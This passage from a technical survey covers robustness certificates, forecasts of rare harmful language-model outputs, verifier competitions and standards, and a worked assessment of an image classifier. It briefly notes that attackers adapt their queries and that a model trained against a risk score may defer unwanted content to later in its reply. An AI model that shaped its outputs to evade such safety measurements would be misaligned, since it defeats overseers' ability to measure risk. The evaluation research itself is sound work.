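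To extend the result to a population, they take m fresh prompts and count the number s with a certificate. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − ψ over the choice of prompts,

P(the answer to a random alteration of a random prompt is correct) ≥ (1 − φ) · max{ 0, s/m − √( ln(2/ψ) / (2m) ) }.

The term in braces is a lower limit on the share of prompts in the population that would receive a certificate. For each such prompt, at least a share 1 − φ of the alterations are harmless. The bound counts every alteration of an uncertified prompt as a failure. The m prompts must be independent draws from the same distribution as future prompts, and future alterations must come from the same source as the tested ones. The paper also assumes that the alteration is independent of the prompt. This is doubtful for internal vectors, since the same change of format can shift two prompts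 differently. However, the step only requires each certificate to be valid for the alterations of its own prompt.

The researchers set aside 30 prompts per task for this step. With φ = 0.1 and ψ = 0.05, the subtracted term is 0.248, so the bound can't exceed 68 percent even if all 30 prompts have certificates. With 10,000 prompts, the bound could reach 89 percent. The table gives averages over tasks for format changes, using Chebyshev's inequality. "Corrected" means the researchers subtracted an estimate of the systematic shift from the model's scores.

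| Model | Certified prompts | Population bound | Certified prompts, corrected | Population bound, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 7.9% | 0.4% | 17.4% | 8.4% |
| Olmo 7B | 8.9% | 3.7% | 36.4% | 22.9% |
| Qwen 8B | 9.4% | 2.0% | 55.7% | 37.9% |

The correction usually lowers accuracy on unaltered prompts, by about 3 to 5 percent on average for format changes. The improved bounds apply only to the corrected model.

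The bounds are low partly because the method treats uncertified prompts as complete failures. The probability being bounded is Mu and Lim's tower robustness, and estimating it directly will usually give a higher lower bound. The certificates are more useful for identifying which prompts the model handles reliably. In the experiments, the model was nearly 100 percent accurate on altered versions of certified prompts.

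These certificates are weaker than a verifier's proof because Zhou and colleagues estimate the range of shifts from samples. For format changes on the reserved prompts, they apparently had only 15 formats. The range of 15 random values misses 12.5 percent of the distribution on average, which is more than the permitted failure share of 10 percent. Users who need a strict guarantee would also have to allow for this error.

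### Forecasting rare outputs in deployment

Language models usually generate text by random sampling, so a prompt that produced a harmless answer once may produce a harmful one later. Let p(x) be the probability that query x leads to an unwanted output. The simplest forecast of the number of failures, which *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses, multiplies the average of p(x) by the expected number of queries. If the average is one in a million, ten million queries will lead to about ten failures. But a small test may contain no failures, in which case the rule of three gives only an upper limit on the average.

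Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from the same test by estimating p(x) for every query, including those whose sampled answers were harmless. They forecast three quantities for n queries in deployment:

- the worst-query risk, which is the largest p(x) among them;
- the behaviour frequency, which is the share of queries with p(x) above a chosen threshold;
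- the aggregate risk, which is the probability of at least one unwanted output when each query gets one answer.

The aggregate risk can be high even if the worst-query risk is low. With 10,000 queries that each have p = 0.0001, the aggregate risk is 63 percent.

The forecast works as follows:

1. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the test and estimate how rare each one is from its rank.
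3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of this rarity as a function of the score.
4. Extend the line to a rarity of 1 in n and convert the score back into a probability.

Suppose the fitted line gives p = 0.001 for the top query in 100 and p = 0.01 for the top query in 1,000. The value of −ln p falls from 6.91 to 4.61, so each tenfold increase in queries divides it by 1.5. The line then predicts p = 0.046 for the top query in 10,000 and p = 0.13 for the top query in 100,000. The line is straight because, according to extreme value theory, which CLEVER also uses, the upper tail of many distributions approaches a straight line on this scale.

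Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information. They made forecasts using 100 to 1,000 queries. For the worst-query risk, they compared the forecasts with results on 10,000 to 90,000 other queries from the same source. In most experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful output, which takes far less computation than sampling many answers and judging them. The table gives the average errors, in powers of ten, of this method and a simpler one that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

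| Quantity | Line through the highest scores | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of about 50, but 72 percent of the forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. The probabilities were often tiny, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. Underestimating the risk can make an unsafe release look acceptable. The method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the normal distribution.

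In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for harmful content. In 75 percent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would have more than a one-half chance of producing such content.

### When the forecast fails

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Testing on queries from earlier use or a small trial release can help meet this condition, but users may find new applications, and attackers may change their queries in response to the model.

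Even ordinary rewording can change how likely a query is to get a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) took 309 harmful requests from a benchmark and had a language model write 25 plain paraphrases of each. The probability of a harmful answer sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is unreliable for the others.

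They then used 30 percent of the 7,725 paraphrases to predict the worst-query risk on the other 70 percent. If F(τ) is the share of queries with a risk of at most τ, the probability that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

With F(τ) = 0.999 and 1,000 queries, this is 63 percent. The predictions agreed well with the results, but the test was easy. The second set was only 2.3 times as large as the first, and if the researchers split the paraphrases at random, as their description suggests, nearly every request had versions in both sets.

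In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found much worse results on real conversations. They took user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that the response began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts for 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60.

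They separate the error into several parts:

- Random variation in the highest test scores usually makes the forecast too high when it relies on only ten scores, because these scores are on average rarer than their ranks suggest.
- Curvature in the tail can cause an error in either direction. If the scores rise faster than the line, the forecast is too low.
- A rare, dangerous kind of query may be missing from the test, which also makes the forecast too low.

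A kind of query missing from the test can cause a large error even when the test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. If one query in 1,000 belongs to a dangerous kind, a test of 250 queries has a 78 percent chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 10,000 will contain about ten. No method can predict the risk of the rare kind from the common queries alone if the two are unrelated. This may explain part of the difference from the results of Jones and colleagues, whose queries on each topic all came from one generating prompt and were probably more alike than real conversations.

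A small difference between the two distributions can matter just as much. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be arbitrarily close in Wasserstein distance and still have very different highest scores in a large enough deployment. Limiting the average drift of inputs therefore does not bound the worst-query risk, although it did bound the loss of accuracy for image classifiers.

They propose training the model so that its highest scores lie closer to the line. On the toxic prompts, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 held-out sets of prompts. However, training against a risk score can make the score less informative, because a model may start its response harmlessly and produce the unwanted content later. They therefore recommend checking the trained model with measurements not used in training.

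## Which measure an assessment should use

The right measure depends on the decision the assessor must make, and especially on who or what chooses the inputs and the changes to them. The table lists the weakest guarantee that answers each of five common questions.

| Question | Weakest guarantee that answers it | What would void the answer |
|---|---|---|
| May this one decision be trusted now? | A certificate for this input at the relevant ε | A change outside the perturbation set, or a label that was wrong before any change |
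| Which of two models is more robust? | Certified accuracy of one above the other's accuracy under attack, on the same inputs | An ε or a norm that doesn't match the intended use |
| How often will the system fail in use? | An upper confidence limit on the failure rate, from random inputs with realistic random changes | Future inputs or changes from a different distribution |
| Can an attacker who picks the input make it fail? | A proof for all inputs above some margin, with a refusal to answer the rest | A change larger than ε, or an input that the network gets wrong without any change |
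| Does a small controller ever misbehave? | A proof that covers every permitted input | A sensor reading outside the permitted region, or a harmful sequence of permitted outputs |

An average over many inputs is too weak a measure for a single decision, because the input at hand may be an exception. An attacker who picks the input can start next to a decision boundary, so a classifier that must answer every input can't be robust against such an attacker. The system has to refuse some inputs, and the robustness proof then covers the answers it gives.

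A proof about a controller's individual outputs may not be enough either. Suppose a verifier proves that a controller never turns a vehicle by more than 2 degrees per step. Forty-five 2-degree turns in the same direction would still turn it by 90 degrees. Part 2 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), an international standard on formal methods, treats reachability (whether the system can get into a given set of states in its environment) as a separate property.

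### Comparing two models

People who compare models rarely have certificates for either, so they usually run the same attacks on both, using the same images. Only the images on which the results differ show which model is better. Suppose model A withstands the attacks on 6,200 of 10,000 images and model B on 6,100. If only A withstands them on 400 images and only B on 300, the standard error of the difference is √700, or about 26, so the difference of 100 is about 3.8 standard errors. If the counts are instead 2,000 and 1,900, the same difference is only 1.6 standard errors and could easily be chance.

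RobustBench, the public ranking described earlier, uses set-level evidence of this kind: accuracy under attack at one fixed ε per norm. Maho, Bonnet and colleagues (2021), in *ROBIC*, object that such values of ε are arbitrary. They found that accuracy under attack falls roughly exponentially with the size D of the change, from its ordinary value η(0):

η(D) = η(0) · exp(−λD).

One proposed measure is the half-distortion, ln 2 / λ, which is the amount of distortion D that halves a network's accuracy. D is the root-mean-square change in pixel values on a scale from 0 to 255.

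The half-distortion does not require choosing ε, but it can give the worse network a better score. AlexNet, an early image classifier, had an accuracy of 56.8 percent and a half-distortion of 0.19. A standard EfficientNet, a later design, had an accuracy of 82.8 percent and a half-distortion of 0.17. By the exponential formula, EfficientNet classifies more images correctly at every D up to about 0.88, where both networks have an accuracy of about 2 percent. Maho and colleagues report ordinary accuracy alongside the half-distortion, and anyone comparing networks needs both figures.

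### What competitions, standards and law ask for

VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers, mostly uses per-input evidence. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines an instance as one network, one property and a time limit. A typical benchmark is a digit classifier with 100 images, each with its own ε.

The score ranks verifiers, not networks. A verifier earns 10 points for either a correct proof or a valid counterexample, so it can get full marks on a network that is fragile at every image. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer, so guessing raises its expected score only if it guesses right more than 93.75 percent of the time.

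In the 2026 competition, a counterexample that met the output condition only to within 0.0001 earned full points but did not overturn another tool's proof, so two tools could give opposite answers and both earn points. That is reasonable in a competition, where rounding can cause the disagreement, but an assessor should count such an image as undecided.

The competition also adopted a new specification format that can describe several copies of a network in one property, which is necessary for stating requirements on pairs of inputs. Izza and Marques-Silva criticize VNN-COMP for taking its inputs from existing datasets. Their criticism is fair if someone reads the results as a claim about all inputs, because the results can't support that claim.

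The 2023 ISO/IEC standard on formal methods requires set-level evidence about a region of inputs, not only certificates at test images. It warns that local guarantees "do not extend to other samples in the dataset". A stability criterion, the standard's term for a test of whether the output stays the same, must hold within a stated domain, "not just for a specific set of examples". The standard gives aircraft collision avoidance as a case where developers can state the valid input values, and acknowledges that this is harder when individual inputs, such as pixels, have no meaning of their own.

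Part 3 of the same series, ISO/IEC's draft *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), covers statistical methods. It requires developers to set thresholds before the assessment, use representative data, and test disturbances both separately and in meaningful combinations. These requirements apply to sets of inputs. The draft describes the methods for estimating failure probabilities as "not sound", meaning that they can't prove there are no failures. It allows CLEVER-type scores only for comparing models. ISO/IEC list Part 3 as a final draft awaiting formal approval.

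One of the draft's criteria lets developers call a system robust if a disturbance reduces its performance by less than a threshold. This criterion can be misleading. Suppose one classifier's accuracy falls from 95 to 90 percent in fog and another's falls from 70 to 68 percent. The second has the smaller drop but makes more than three times as many errors in fog. An assessor should also set a minimum for performance in fog.

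EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, also focuses on sets of inputs. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, it asks applicants to verify that a trained model is stable over its whole operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the component is meant to work. It also asks them to verify robustness in adverse conditions. Certificates at test images can help with this verification, but they don't cover the inputs between those images.

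Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. It lists adversarial examples among the attacks that developers must address where appropriate. The article doesn't specify an ε, a failure rate, or whether evidence should be per-input or set-level. But because the duty covers a system's whole lifecycle, certifying a handful of inputs could hardly satisfy it.

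Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. Once the European Commission has published the reference of a harmonised European standard in the Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The European committee for AI standards collaborated on Part 2 of the ISO/IEC series, but following an ISO/IEC standard doesn't create this presumption by itself.

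### Worst-case or probabilistic robustness

The best argument for worst-case guarantees is that attackers search for changes that flip a decision rather than choosing changes at random. An attacker who can compute gradients may find such a change at once, even if only one change in a billion flips the decision. Izza and Marques-Silva add that an input distribution makes some inputs unlikely but excludes none, and that developers have to infer the distribution from a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

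The best argument against worst-case scores is that noise, weather and wear are not chosen to make a network fail. In the earlier example of a linear classifier, noise much larger than the robustness radius almost never changed the label, yet a worst-case score would rate that classifier poorly even if nobody ever attacked it. Mu and Lim object to worst-case scores on similar grounds. Sampling also works for changes that nobody can describe mathematically. For example, a tester needs only photographs taken in the rain, while a verifier needs a formula for how rain changes an image.

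Robey and colleagues (2022) take a position between these two in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*. They require the network to be correct under most changes to each input rather than all of them:

P( f(x + δ) = y ) ≥ 1 − ρ,

where δ is a random change and ρ the tolerated share of harmful ones. Setting ρ to zero gives almost the worst-case requirement, apart from changes that have zero probability. They argue that worst-case training sacrifices too much ordinary accuracy to a few rare changes, and that a small ρ avoids much of this cost.

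The share of harmful changes is hard to optimize directly, so training can instead minimize the average loss over the worst share ρ of changes. Suppose nine of ten changes to an image give a loss of 0.1 and the other gives a loss of 5. Ordinary training on random changes would minimize the average, 0.59, and worst-case training would minimize the maximum, 5. With ρ = 0.2, this method minimizes the average of the two largest losses, 2.55, so the rare bad change has more weight than in ordinary training but is not the only change that counts, as it is in worst-case training.

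How much protection a probabilistic guarantee gives depends on the attacker. If 1 percent of the changes to an image are harmful, an attacker who can try only one random change succeeds 1 percent of the time. With 100 random attempts, the chance of success is 63 percent, and an attacker who follows gradients may need only a few steps. A probabilistic guarantee therefore suits systems whose inputs vary naturally, or whose attackers cannot search for harmful changes or try repeatedly.

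Many real attackers are in between, because they can submit inputs and see the labels but can't see inside the network. Maho and colleagues found that the half-distortion was on average about 20 times larger for a label-only attack limited to 5,000 queries than for a gradient attack. The ranking of networks also changed. An EfficientNet trained with NoisyStudent did slightly better than the standard one against the gradient attack (0.19 compared with 0.17) but worse against the label-only attack (2.37 compared with 3.56). The larger figures are looser upper bounds on the same radii, so a better attack could lower them.

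Wang and colleagues describe a German standard that similarly separates adversarial robustness from robustness to corrupted data, such as blurred or badly transmitted images. A system that faces both adversarial attacks and corrupted data needs both measures.

### When the perturbation set is wrong

A worst-case guarantee depends on the chosen perturbation set, which can include changes that should alter the label. For example, a verifier may report as a counterexample an altered 0 that the network labels a 6, even though a person would also see a 6. In the 2025 workshop paper *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues measured how often this happens. They ran a leading verifier on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and had 9 or 13 other classifiers label each counterexample. They counted it as a false positive if at least about 30 percent of these classifiers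 agreed with the network's new label.

The reported false-positive rates of 6.9 percent for MNIST and 1.95 percent for CIFAR-10 match only the first network in each group. The reported counts for all the networks give rates of 5.7 percent for MNIST and 3.4 percent for CIFAR-10.

Because the classifiers are an imperfect substitute for a human expert, Afzal and colleagues also checked the counterexamples for one network per dataset by hand. On MNIST, 13 of the 48 counterexamples that the classifiers had labelled false positives were real errors, and 44 of the 647 they had labelled real errors were false positives. That makes 79 false positives among 695 counterexamples, or 11.4 percent, although the paper reports 12.86 percent. For CIFAR-10, the false positive rate was 5.7 percent. The researchers made these judgements themselves, so independent experts might find different rates.

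A follow-up experiment suggests that false positives affect the verdict on a network less than these rates imply. Afzal and colleagues relaxed the property to allow any label the other classifiers had given the original image, then reran the verifier on the same MNIST network. The number of verified images rose only from 294 to 307 out of 993. For most images whose first counterexample was debatable, the verifier found another that violated the relaxed property. Afzal and colleagues conclude that verifiers can fail to declare a network trustworthy when experts would trust it. That may be true at individual images, but this network still had counterexamples at 660 images after the hand check removed 22 more false positives.

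The perturbation set can also leave out changes that matter. If brighter light raises every pixel by 0.2, the new image lies far outside an l∞ ball of radius 0.03, so a certificate at that radius doesn't cover it. Most of the ball consists of pixel noise that no change in lighting would produce. An assessor who cares about lighting can use a perturbation set in which only brightness varies, which is a line instead of a 784-dimensional ball. The standard on formal methods gives a similar example, in which a network must still classify a car as a car under every rotation of up to 5 degrees.

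Changes in weather and sensor wear are harder to describe with a formula. The draft on statistical methods suggests tests with changed weather, background noise or degraded sensors. These tests give failure rates only for the conditions in the data, so an assessor needs new data to extend a result from light rain to heavy snow.

### A worked case

Suppose a buyer wants 95 percent confidence that a photograph classifier fails on at most 1 percent of inputs in use. The classifier fails on an image if it gives the wrong label after one random, realistic disturbance of that image. The assessor has 10,000 new labelled images, independently drawn from the intended use, and fixes the target and ε in advance.

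The classifier passes if it has 83 failures or fewer, because the exact upper limit on the failure rate is then below 1 percent. It fails if it has 118 or more, because the lower limit is then above 1 percent. Any number in between is inconclusive, even 90, which is an observed rate of only 0.9 percent.

*ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds the same three verdicts into a tool for testing compiled networks. It also points out that ordinary confidence limits are not valid for an assessor who checks the results repeatedly and stops as soon as they look good. Stopping early requires wider limits that allow for every check.

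Suppose the results are as follows:

- The network misclassifies 40 of the unaltered images.
- It misclassifies 70 images after one random disturbance each.
- It misclassifies 1,300 images under attack at ε, including the 40.
- A verifier certifies 8,100 correctly classified images at ε.
- The remaining 600 images are undecided.

| Claim | Does the evidence support it? |
|---|---|
| The classifier fails on at most 1% of inputs in use, with disturbances like those tested | Yes. The upper limit is 0.85%. |
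| It is correct and robust at ε on at least 80% of inputs in use | Yes. The lower limit is 80.3%. |
| Attacks within ε cause failures on at most 1% of inputs in use | No. The true share is at least 12.4%. |
| The decision on the next image is robust | Only if the verifier certifies that image. |
| The failure rate is at most 1% in every class | Only with enough images per class: at least 299, even if none fails. |
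| The failure rate is at most one in a million | No. That would take about 3 million images without a failure. |
| The failure rate is at most 1% in snow | Only if a separate test in snow shows it. |

Running the verifier for longer can't establish the claim about attacks, because the 1,300 failures will remain whatever the results for the undecided images. The developer would have to change the network or limit what an attacker can do.

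The tests should use the program that will be deployed. When a compiler speeds up a network, it reorders the arithmetic, and the different rounding can change the labels. Li and colleagues checked 840 times whether a compiled network disagreed with the original on at most 0.1 percent of random changes to a given input. They accepted that claim in 817 checks, rejected it in 4 and reached no decision in 19.

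If the assessor tested only the original network but knows that the compiled one disagrees with it on at most 0.1 percent of disturbed inputs in use, the upper limit rises from 0.85 percent to 0.95 percent for the compiled network, which still meets the target. A check around a single image doesn't establish that 0.1 percent limit. The certificates don't carry over in the same way, since one disagreement inside a certified ball can make the certificate false for the compiled network.

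The system can still meet the target under attack if it is allowed to refer images to a person. It would run the verifier on every arriving image and answer only when it obtains a certificate at ε. If an attacker has changed an accepted image by up to ε, the network still gives it the same label as the original, as with the margin threshold described earlier. An accepted answer can therefore be wrong only if the network misclassifies the original image. The network made 40 such errors in the test, so the upper limit on wrong accepted answers is 0.52 percent of all inputs.

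However, a person may have to examine up to 19 percent of the images even when nobody attacks. An attacker can also force more referrals, because an image is sure to pass after every such change only if its label is constant within 2ε and the verifier can prove it each time. Neither the 0.52 percent figure nor the guarantee for proxy certificates applies if an attacker can choose the starting image.
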